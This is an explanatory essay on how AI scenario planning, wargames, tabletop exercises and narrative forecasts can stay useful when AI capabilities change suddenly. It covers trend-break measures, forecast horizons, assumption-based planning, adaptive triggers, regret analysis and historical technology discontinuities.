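# Building AI scenarios that stay useful when capabilities change suddenly

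## The four methods and the problem of sudden capability change

Scenario planning, wargames, red-team tabletop exercises and narrative forecasts are four methods of preparing for futures that nobody can predict with confidence. Governments, AI laboratories and research groups use all four for advanced AI. Each uses scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of how the future could unfold, with or without probabilities. They differ in who writes the scenario, who acts in it and whether anyone can change how it ends.

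All four methods have difficulty with AI. Any AI scenario rests on assumptions about what systems will be able to do by a certain date, but capability sometimes departs sharply from its earlier trend, either in its level or in its rate of change. Such a capability discontinuity can make a scenario obsolete while readers are still discussing it. The harm depends on the method, the kind of discontinuity, and what the users wanted from the exercise.

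### Scenario planning

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting scenarios and testing plans against all of them. Most writers credit the idea to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, according to *Scenario planning*, a short history by SRI, a research institute that helped turn the technique into a business tool. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how the technique moved from postwar American nuclear defence projects to corporate planning from the late 1960s, where Shell became its best-known user after the 1973 oil crisis.

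GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British government's manual for futures work, gives roughly this procedure. Participants list the forces that might change a policy area and rate each for importance and uncertainty. Those that score high on both are the critical uncertainties, and the manual recommends starting with at least ten. The group turns them into axes, each running between two opposite outcomes, and picks two independent axes. Crossing these gives four quadrants, each a possible world that the participants name and describe in writing. Officials can then test a policy in all four worlds, looking for a robust option, meaning one that performs acceptably in all of them, even if it isn't the best in any. They can also draw up signposts, which are observable events that would show which world is arriving.

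Two axes are few for a subject like AI, but each added axis multiplies the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, cites a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield in which five parameters, with three to six values each, gave 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used fourteen parameters, which gave 15,116,544 combinations, and cut these to four by computer, using a survey of experts. Planners must therefore discard most possible futures before they begin to write, and their scenarios will not cover a sudden change along an axis they discarded.

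### Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing or competing actors, and those decisions change what happens next. The purpose is to study human decisions, including illogical ones. Prussian officers trained on a map game, *Kriegsspiel*, from the 1820s. The US Navy used wargames extensively before the Second World War, and *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the military considered those games instrumental to victory in the Pacific. GAO distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real forces, and from computer simulations, which mostly produce numbers.

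Adjudication means deciding, by rules or by judgement, what the players' actions cause. It is the delicate part of a game about new technology, because there is no record of what an untried capability would do. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes games in which a technology arrives as a deus ex machina and transforms the story.

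A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion, usually lasting hours, in which participants in assigned roles respond to a prepared crisis. A red team plays the adversary or looks for ways a plan could fail. Emergency planners and foreign ministries have long used crisis exercises, and people have adopted much the same format for AI. *Rehearsing the Future*, for example, comes from a group that built a digital simulation of an election crisis after one member had taken part in a pandemic drill and a foreign-policy exercise. Tabletop exercises and wargames overlap. GAO notes that in the US Department of Defense, "tabletop exercise" typically refers to a structured kind of wargame for finding gaps in capability. The useful distinction is whether the players' choices change the next event or the organisers have already written it.

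### Narrative forecasts

A narrative forecast is a single dated story of the future, written as a best guess and specific enough for others to check. Its use as a method for AI goes back to 2021. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to a two-day event to write plausible histories of the coming years, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, then amend and repeat. He published his own contribution, *What 2026 looks like*, that August. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as having happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on.

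Writing in this way keeps a story consistent, but it also makes each guess depend on the ones before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year's chapter has a 70% chance of being broadly right if the earlier chapters were. The chance that five chapters in a row are all broadly right is then about 17%. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that each year was his best guess at a plausible continuation and that he had no confidence that every detail would come true.

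Prediction is only one purpose of these stories. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, an account of a later workshop, gives four reasons for writing them: to clarify one's own views, to raise neglected considerations, to explain oneself to others, and to register forecasts for later comparison with events. Some dated stories are not forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, presents one by Kokotajlo's team as a road map of what ought to happen, so marking it against events would make little sense.

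### How the methods compare

| Method | What the designers fix in advance | Who makes decisions | Does the future branch? | What comes out | Usual time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | The question, the time span and the axes of uncertainty | The writers, then the officials who test policies | Yes, into separate futures, often four | Several narratives, tested policies, signposts | A workshop of 4–5 hours with at least 8–12 people; weeks to months for the full process (GO-Science). Mostly staff time |
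| Wargame | The starting situation, the roles and the rules of adjudication | Players acting for competing sides | Yes, at every move, though one session follows one path | A record of moves and an analysis for the sponsor | A few hours to months; $200,000–$500,000 for most awards from one Pentagon fund (GAO) |
| Red-team tabletop exercise | The crisis, the roles and most of the sequence of events | Participants in role, with a red team as adversary | Little | An after-action report: what participants did, asked for and concluded | Hours, plus preparation. Mostly staff time |
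| Narrative forecast | The starting point and the length of each step | The author, on behalf of every actor | No | One dated story that others can check | Six hours to two days as a workshop; longer for a polished story. Mostly authors' time |

The cost column is rough. Pentagon bodies told GAO that they had spent at least $279 million on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, but they do not have to track such spending, and GAO calls the total neither comprehensive nor reliable. Time may matter more than money. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, took its scenarios on advanced AI through several rounds of feedback over several months, and AI capabilities can change a lot in that time. Scenario planning also usually covers a long period by the standards of AI. GO-Science advises looking at least five years ahead and generally ten to twenty, whereas Kokotajlo's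 method advances one year at a time.

### Transformative AI, take-off and the predictability horizon

Many AI scenarios end, or change character, when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or either world war. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

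Even so, the definition is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the definitions in use, finds it far from obvious what a change on that scale would involve. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses the definition "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Both papers define the technology by its social effects, so no benchmark score can show when it has arrived, and two readers of the same scenario may disagree about whether its ending has happened.

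Take-off is a period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise much faster than before. Researchers used to argue about whether it would be fast or slow. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a shift towards asking whether it would be continuous, and cites the researcher Paul Christiano for the continuous view. Christiano expects AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% economic growth to come before AI powerful enough for 100%, probably by some years. The distinction matters to planners because it affects how much warning they get. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that a continuous take-off would give governments more notice and make regulation easier, though still not easy. But a continuous take-off could also be over within months, which is too quick for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

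The predictability horizon is the time after which a forecast's error exceeds what the decision at hand can tolerate. It therefore depends on the decision as well as the forecast. A two-year error in the date of a new AI capability may be tolerable when siting a power station, but not when scheduling security tests for the next model. The horizon exists because, as GO-Science observes, most forecasting models project past trends using fixed assumptions about how the system works, and become less reliable as the world departs from those assumptions.

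### Three kinds of break

A capability can jump in level, its rate of progress can change, or the rules of the situation around it can change. These breaks cause different kinds of damage, and only the jump in level has a well-established measure.

AI Impacts (2019), a research group that looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, expresses a jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to deliver the same gain. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

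Size of jump in years = (new value − trend value at that date) ÷ the trend's yearly rise

Suppose an index of AI capability rises 14 points a year and stood at 100 a year ago, so the trend value today is 114. A new system scores 135, which is 21 points above trend, a jump of 1.5 years at the past rate (21 ÷ 14). AI Impacts gets the same result by dividing the whole 35-point gain by the past rate, which gives 2.5 years of progress, and then subtracting the one year that passed. Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a catch-up after a long pause from counting as a jump.

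AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" only if it equals at least ten years of progress on the earlier trend, and "large" only at a hundred. Those thresholds suit a survey of technological history, but a policy with a two-year timetable could fail after a jump of eighteen months. The measure also depends on which trend the analyst chooses, and it doesn't work when a metric starts from zero, because any first step then equals infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately.

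A change in rate is harder to recognise. Suppose the invented index makes no jump but doubles its pace to 28 points a year. It then gains 14 points a year on the old trend, and after eighteen months it is 21 points above it, the same gap the jump produced. A single reading on that day would not show which break had occurred. A year later, the gap would still be 21 points after the jump, but 35 points after the change of pace. If a decision can be made safely with an error of up to 14 points, a forecast from the old trend fails on the day of the jump, but only a year after the change of pace.

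After a pure jump, forecasters can move the trend line up and keep its slope. After a change in rate, they need a new slope, which takes several data points to estimate. AI Impacts describes analysts accepting a "new faster growth mode" only after multiple years of surprisingly fast progress. A take-off would be a change in rate where the rate keeps rising. AI Impacts reasons that a loop of AI improving AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but the effect could be much the same to people living through it.

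Such an index does not show a change in the rules, such as when a company or state that nobody had counted acquires a leading model, or when AI systems begin to make decisions that people used to make. A wargame with seats for two governments and one laboratory has no place for the newcomer. A tabletop exercise that assumes a minister will have an afternoon to think becomes misleading if software now acts in seconds. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of global environmental scenarios, calls this sort of event a "discontinuity", meaning a significant shift in a system's structure as opposed to a shock from which it recovers. The paper argues that mainstream scenario work has a "continuity bias", which it attributes to a belief in gradual change, scientific caution, closeness to governments, and the convenience of equations fitted to the past. It acknowledges that it gives little coverage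 to business and military scenarios, where surprise may get more attention, so its criticism does not automatically apply to all four methods.

### What "useful after a break" could mean

In the most demanding sense, a scenario stays useful if it is still accurate after the sudden capability change, with events matching its description, including the dates. This is a natural test for narrative forecasts, but scenario planners mostly decline it, and GO-Science states explicitly that scenarios are not predictions.

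A weaker claim is that the work still covers what happened, meaning that at least one scenario, or one path that players took, resembled it, even if nobody thought it likely. GO-Science expects parts of several scenarios to come true, but no single scenario to come true as a whole. Coverage is useful only if the scenarios are specific, because a vague enough set would cover any outcome.

The work should also still point to good decisions, which it can do even when its predictions are wrong. A story might name the wrong country as the thief of an AI model and still lead a laboratory to secure its servers in time. Kokotajlo's team reports in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that writing out its own plan as a concrete story changed its policy priorities. This is evidence that the exercise changes minds, but not that it improves decisions. GO-Science concedes that it is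 hard to prove afterwards that this kind of work led to a good decision.

Finally, an exercise might have trained people to act faster or more sensibly in a crisis unlike the one they rehearsed. This is the traditional case for wargames. *Forging Wargamers*, a volume on military wargaming education, says that players remember their pivotal decisions for the rest of their lives and that games are educational by nature. Players can remember a wrong lesson just as vividly, so the only real check is to compare how they and similar people who never played respond to a new crisis.

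## What theory says a scenario can do after a break in the trend

A detailed scenario will probably be inaccurate even if no trend breaks, because the probabilities of its steps multiply, as they did for the five yearly chapters of a narrative forecast. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all ten happen is about 0.11. An eleventh step at 0.8 would add detail but lower the probability to about 0.09. Experiments on probability judgement have found that readers tend to feel the more detailed story is more likely.

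The same forecast scores much higher when graded step by step. On average, eight of the ten steps come true, and the chance that at least seven do is 88%. A forecast can therefore be likely to fail as a whole and still get most of its steps right, so graders have to decide beforehand whether to score the whole forecast or its individual steps.

### When the steps depend on one another

The steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. If a new training method works, it may bring better coding agents, faster research and a worried government together. Calculating the probability of the whole story therefore requires the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If we know only that each of ten steps has a probability of 0.8 on its own, the probability of the whole story could be anywhere from zero, if at least one step always fails, to 0.8, if either all ten happen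 or none do.

In an invented case between those extremes, AI research is equally likely to be in a fast period, when each step has a probability of 0.98, or a slow one, when each has a probability of 0.62. Taken alone, each step still has a probability of 0.8, but the whole story now has a probability of 0.41, nearly four times the figure for independent steps.

The shared cause also means that one failed step makes the later steps less likely. If the first step fails, the chance that this is a slow period rises to 95%, and the probability of each later step drops from 80% to 64%. A sudden change in capabilities can damage a story in the same way, because many of its steps depend on one assumption about the pace of progress. Writers can judge how well a story would survive a break by finding the assumption that the most steps share.

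### Why an improbable story can still be useful

A laboratory might secure its servers because of a story about theft. If the work costs $1 million and would avoid a $20 million loss when someone tries to steal its model, it is worth doing if the chance of an attempt is above 5%, which is the cost divided by the loss. A story about one particular theft, with a named culprit and a date, may be far less likely than that. But the decision depends on the combined probability of all the futures in which somebody tries, including those nobody has written down.

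*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) retells a business case of this kind from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. European countries had an informal agreement to leave no more than 35% of their gas and oil markets open to the Soviet Union, which helped keep prices high. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union opened up, the limit was lifted and cheap gas reached Europe. Shell acted on the scenario because it was plausible, without waiting for it to become likely. It pushed down the cost of the platform and declined to buy oil fields and rival companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The case illustrates the reasoning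 but is weak evidence for the method, because a merely cautious company would have gained too and the account comes from a champion of scenario planning.

### How far ahead a trend can carry a scenario

Scenarios about AI usually borrow their dates from a trend, and a short derivation gives the predictability horizon of such a trend. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and analysts agree only that this length doubles every four to seven months. After *t* months the fast forecast is 2^(*t*/4) hours and the slow one is 2^(*t*/7) hours. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 2^(*t*(1/4 − 1/7)). Setting that ratio equal to the largest error the decision can tolerate, and solving for *t*, gives:

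Horizon = log₂(tolerable ratio) ÷ (1/fast doubling time − 1/slow doubling time)

If the decision can tolerate a tenfold error from relying on the wrong forecast, the horizon is log₂(10) ÷ (1/4 − 1/7), or about 31 months. By then, task length reaches about 22 hours under the slow forecast and about 215 hours under the fast one, or roughly half a week's work compared with more than five weeks' work.

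If a break makes a doubling time of two months possible, the horizon falls to log₂(10) ÷ (1/2 − 1/7), or about 9 months. This happens even if progress does not speed up, as long as analysts can no longer rule out the faster rate. For a decision that can tolerate only a twofold error, the horizon falls from about 9 months to less than 3.

If capability might suddenly quadruple and then grow at the old rates, the tenfold horizon falls from 31 months to 12. A jump of this size takes the same 19 months off the horizon at any tolerance, as long as the horizon was longer than that. The wider range of rates instead divides every horizon by more than three, so it hurts long-range plans most. Research that narrowed the range of doubling times to between four and five months would extend the tenfold horizon to 66 months. The formula overestimates horizons in a take-off because it holds each doubling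 time constant, when doubling times would keep shrinking.

Measuring today's systems more precisely extends a forecast less than one might hope. AI Impacts compares this to pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. A starting measurement a hundred times coarser would shorten the forecast by only about three bounces. In the AI example, most of the error comes from the rate rather than the starting position, but it also multiplies, so forecasters have to improve their knowledge many times over to forecast a little further ahead.

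### Whether anyone can foresee what smarter machines would do

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that forecasting would fail altogether after one kind of break. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) starts from the premise that technology will produce minds more intelligent than people. Those minds would then drive progress, including the design of still more intelligent minds, on ever shorter timescales. Vinge compares this with the rise of humans. Other animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by testing possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. Vinge calls this a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

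The argument for unpredictability rests mainly on minds that differ from human minds in quality, not just in speed. Vinge draws this distinction and asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Much of what people know about people might still apply to a mind that was only faster than a human one, so speed alone would not justify so strong a conclusion.

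*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI theory encyclopedia Arbital, gives a tighter version of the argument using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did, so its programmers had to give up predicting its moves when they built a program stronger than themselves.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they could still predict that it would win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses this difference between moves and outcomes to reply to Vinge, and illustrates it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. RandomBlue chooses each move at random, using the probabilities a spectator would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore identical for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and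 RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably stronger than it looks, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing what a system is good at achieving therefore supports predictions that can't be made from a list of its likely moves alone.

Some predictions about a system are possible without knowing its goal. In an Arbital example, people find an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that it moved electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Finney (1998), in an online debate about Vinge's essay, argued that people might be like ants to superhuman minds, but that even ants can predict some of what people do.

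Vinge softened the claim in that debate, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998), who had objected to the word "unknowable", found little to dispute in the milder wording.

The chess reply also has limits. Spectators can predict that Deep Blue will win because its designers built it to win and the rules of chess do not change. A scenario about take-off may have neither advantage, since the goals of the AI systems may be in dispute and a change in the rules is one of the breaks that planners fear. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI system with access to the internet, money and laboratories can act in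 many more ways, so planners can rule out less.

It makes sense for a scenario writer to keep claims that depend on constraints and drop those that depend on particular moves. "The laboratory's systems will need far more electricity, and new power stations take years to build" could survive a large jump in capability, but "In March the system persuades a supplier to divert its chips" probably would not. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised computing professionals to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, rather than accept any trend extrapolation or single grand projection. Three of the talk's four scenarios followed different paths for computing power: collapse, levelling off, and growth that continued until it produced superhuman minds. Vinge acknowledges in the slides that this approach does not cover every possible surprise.

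### Planning from assumptions

If forecasts fail beyond a certain point in the future, and that point may suddenly move closer, planners can work from their existing plan instead, as they do in assumption-based planning. James Dewar and others at RAND developed this method for the US Army after trend-based planning proved a poor guide to a future thirty years away. Dewar and colleagues divide it into five steps, shown here with an invented agency that tests AI models before release.

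1. List the assumptions behind the plan. The agency assumes that it will have twelve weeks with each new model.
2. Find the assumptions that matter most and could fail. Dewar, in a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if plausible events could overturn it. The twelve weeks are both.
3. Define signposts. One might be that two developers in a row give the agency less than eight weeks.
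4. Define shaping actions, which are attempts to keep the assumption true. The agency could seek a law that guarantees access.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The agency could build automatic tests that run in three days.

It is hard to imagine changes that today's trends do not already suggest. In a study for the Army, Dewar and colleagues asked sixteen experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to pretend that they had just woken from thirty years' sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought both possible and important. One question was whether there had been substantial breakthroughs in weapons technology. Such breakthroughs would threaten the Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would remain effective.

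In the fifth step, the planners write a scenario in which the assumption has already failed, treat that failure as certain, and ask what they would wish they had done. Scenario planning usually runs in the opposite order, with officials turning to the plan last. A scenario that starts from a broken assumption is certain to be relevant to the organisation, although planners can't guarantee that their set of scenarios is complete.

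Planners can then test which actions cannot wait. If they expect a warning before the assumption fails, they ask whether it would leave enough time for the action. If they expect no warning, they ask whether the action would still help if it began after the failure. If the answer is no in either case, they should consider acting now. The same reasoning determines how far ahead to plan. Dewar and colleagues give the example of an assumption that is safe for 25 years and needs a hedge that takes eight. Work on the hedge can wait 17 years, so planners can leave the assumption out of today's planning. If an assumption is safe for 20 years but its hedge takes 20 years, they need to start today.

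Suppose, for example, that a programme to train AI inspectors takes 24 months. With a predictability horizon of 31 months, officials can wait for a reliable forecast that they will need inspectors. If a break in the trend shortens the horizon to 9 months, that forecast will come too late to train anyone in time. Officials must then either start training when the need is only plausible or find a quicker policy.

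Signposts are useful only when the evidence for them is clear. The Army study found technological signposts fairly clear, since a public demonstration usually comes well before soldiers receive a weapon, but political signposts were harder to judge. Even if the United Nations intervened in seven conflicts in a row, that would not prove it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Technological warning can also fail, and the study cites the anti-tank weapons that caused surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as a reason to hedge immediately. The equivalent in AI is a model that its developer uses privately for months before announcing it.

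Assumption-based planning also needs a real plan to work on. When RAND applied it to a list of equipment the Army wanted, drawn up without regard to cost, the exercise revealed almost nothing because nobody had yet made the difficult choices that expose assumptions. An AI strategy that lists a dozen priorities but no budget would have the same problem.

There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises, and what there is comes from its developers. Dewar recalls telling a manufacturing company in late 2000 that its plans assumed an endless boom. The downturn came before the company had fully considered this, and Dewar says the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised either.

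### Pathways and triggers

Adaptive pathways link signposts to a planned sequence of decisions. The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) includes a version called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Planners draw something like a railway map, where each policy is a line that ends when conditions stop it from meeting its aim. Junctions before that point mark where they can switch to another policy, so the map shows which early choices keep later ones open. A trigger is the signpost reading at which the switch has to begin, and it must come early enough for the new policy to be ready in time.

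The trigger follows from the same doubling arithmetic as the horizon:

Trigger level = failure level ÷ 2^(time needed to switch ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a voluntary testing scheme stops being adequate once AI systems can complete 100-hour tasks, and its legal replacement takes twelve months to set up. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, work on the replacement must start when it reaches about 30 hours. If it doubles every four months, work must start at 12.5 hours. A careful government would choose 12.5 hours, which is early enough for every rate it had considered. But if a break then cut the doubling time to two months, systems would reach 100-hour tasks in six months, and the replacement would arrive six months late. To finish in time, the government would have had to start at about one and a half hours, when hardly anyone saw a need for the replacement.

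So a trigger still depends on a forecast, but it requires much less from one than a fixed timetable does. The officials need only a limit on how fast capability could rise after it reaches 12.5 hours, not the date when it will get there. They can also shorten the switch, for example by drafting the law in advance. If setting up the replacement took only six months, the 12.5-hour trigger would be just early enough even if capability doubled every two months.

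### Choosing a policy that holds up in many futures

Robust decision making uses computers to test a policy against far more futures than a group could write. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for what they call deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the world works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They recommend using hundreds to millions of scenarios, far more than the eight in RAND's later set of futures for artificial general intelligence.

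The procedure starts with four lists: the actions policymakers could take, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures different people would use to judge success, and the possible relationships among them. A computer combines these into a large collection of scenarios. People propose a policy, and the computer searches the collection for futures in which the policy does badly. They then revise the policy and search again. In a trial on global economic growth and the environment, Lempert and colleagues found no robust fixed policy, so they turned to policies that changed with events. The most successful included a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes such a valve for climate policy as a way to ensure that emissions fall without the reductions becoming too expensive.

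One measure of robustness is regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to invented payoffs for a government deciding when to build the capacity to oversee advanced AI, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret, three futures | Take-off, trigger fires too late | Largest regret, four futures |
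|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (5) | 0 (7) | 7 | 0 (5) | 7 |
| Build now | 7 (3) | 9 (0) | 3 (4) | 4 | 5 (0) | 4 |
| Staged, with a trigger | 8 (2) | 8 (1) | 7 (0) | 2 | 0 (5) | 5 |

With three futures, the staged policy is the best choice only in a take-off, but it has the smallest maximum regret, at 2, compared with 4 for building now and 7 for waiting. The Centre for Future Generations looks for this sort of robust option in its own AI scenarios.

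In the fourth future, the trigger fires too late. The staged policy then achieves nothing, while capacity built earlier is worth 5. The staged policy's largest regret rises to 5 and that of building now stays at 4, so building now becomes the choice, even though no payoff in the first three futures has changed. The staged policy was robust only against the futures in the table, which did not include one where the trigger failed. Anyone who presents an adaptive policy as robust should first test it against a future in which its signposts fail.

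Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy the regret rule favours. Suppose someone adds a crash programme with payoffs of 0, 14 and 0 in the original three futures. Nobody using the rule would choose it, since its largest regret is 10. But it raises the best result under continued progress from 9 to 14, so the largest regret becomes 6 for the staged policy and 5 for building now, and building now wins again. Before relying on a result, officials should check whether it depends on one option with an extreme payoff.

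### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so the late trigger counts as heavily at odds of a thousand to one as at even odds. People who favour probabilities consider this a serious defect. If slow and continued progress in the same table are equally likely, the staged policy does better on average than building now unless the trigger comes too late in more than four take-offs out of nine, or about 44%. Officials with good reason to put that risk at 5% would choose the wrong policy if they followed the regret rule.

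Limited money also forces planners to consider probabilities. Convergence Analysis promotes scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, but accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove that judgement, because a minister who reads four scenarios without them may treat all four as equally likely or prepare for the most vivid.

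Opponents reply that the numbers would be falsely precise. A transition to transformative AI has no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate, and the people best placed to estimate its dangers disagree. Convergence Analysis cites a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, debated existential risks for months. Their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge, according to results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. This disagreement closely fits the definition of deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and argues that analysts should aim for better decisions instead.

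A low probability also gives people a reason to stop thinking about an event. Dewar and colleagues allow planners who have too many vulnerable assumptions to drop the least risky, where risk is roughly importance multiplied by probability, but warn against doing so early. Planners would once have ruled out the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe because it looked so unlikely, yet it happened.

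Part of the disagreement is about whether a probability should apply to a single story or to a class of futures. A complete story with ten steps has a tiny probability however plausible its theme, so giving it a figure will mislead. A class of futures, such as "task length doubles in under three months for a whole year", can sensibly have a probability, and an observer can check later whether it occurred. Scenario writers could give probabilities only for such classes, and leave them off the stories that illustrate them.

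Analysts can also start with the decision and work back to the probability that would change it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the method as combining decision analysis, assumption-based planning, scenarios and computer modelling, so it allows probabilities. Lempert and colleagues use them late in the analysis, when they compare the expected regret of their safety-valve policy with that of its best rival in the futures where the safety valve does worst. In the oversight example, officials would only have to agree on whether the trigger would fail more or less than 44% of the time. If one adviser said 5% and another 20%, both would choose the staged policy. If one said 20% and another 70%, the next step would be to rehearse the trigger and see how long the government takes to act.

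## How often AI progress breaks trend and how far ahead forecasts hold

Whether a trigger fires in time depends on how often and how far AI capability departs from its trend. The two records planners can use are the history of other technologies and a few years of AI measurements.

### Jumps in the history of technology

In 2015, AI Impacts offered the public bounties for examples of abrupt progress, then looked into the promising ones and gathered data on the trends behind them. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken on the past trend, which they extended as a straight line or exponential curve. They called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

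*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each caused a robust jump equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Another five events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the fitted curve, but those trends were too noisy or short for this to be clearly remarkable.

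About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump, but that figure can't be used as the odds for AI because AI Impacts picked trends it thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur in similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate list of 50 technologies, of which 12 had "big" jumps. If closer study confirmed a third of those as large and robust, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the post suggests that even this may be too high.

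The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier warships better. People who say that a new AI model broke the trend have also chosen a curve, often without mentioning it.

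The estimated chance of a jump also depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per data point. Grace found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI models set four to six records a year on some measure, the chance of a large jump each year is 0.1% by the first figure and 5–8% by the second. Neither figure covers jumps of less than ten years of progress, which could still make a policy fail.

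Fifteen of the study's 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductors to over 90 kelvin, from around 30 the year before, and related materials raised it to about 125 by 1988. A jump is therefore a reason to suspect that faster progress will follow, although Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking.

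Some jumps were also foreseeable. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had the range. The AI equivalent might be an agent that becomes steadily more reliable until it can finish a whole job unattended. Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years.

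### The break in 2024 and the models above the trend in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The highest score has since risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

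Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested what sort of break this was. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted later results, and repeated the test with later cutoff dates. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had both a jump in level and a trend about two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data cannot determine the exact rate.

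The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models intensively on these tasks. Progress in diplomacy or management may not have sped up as much.

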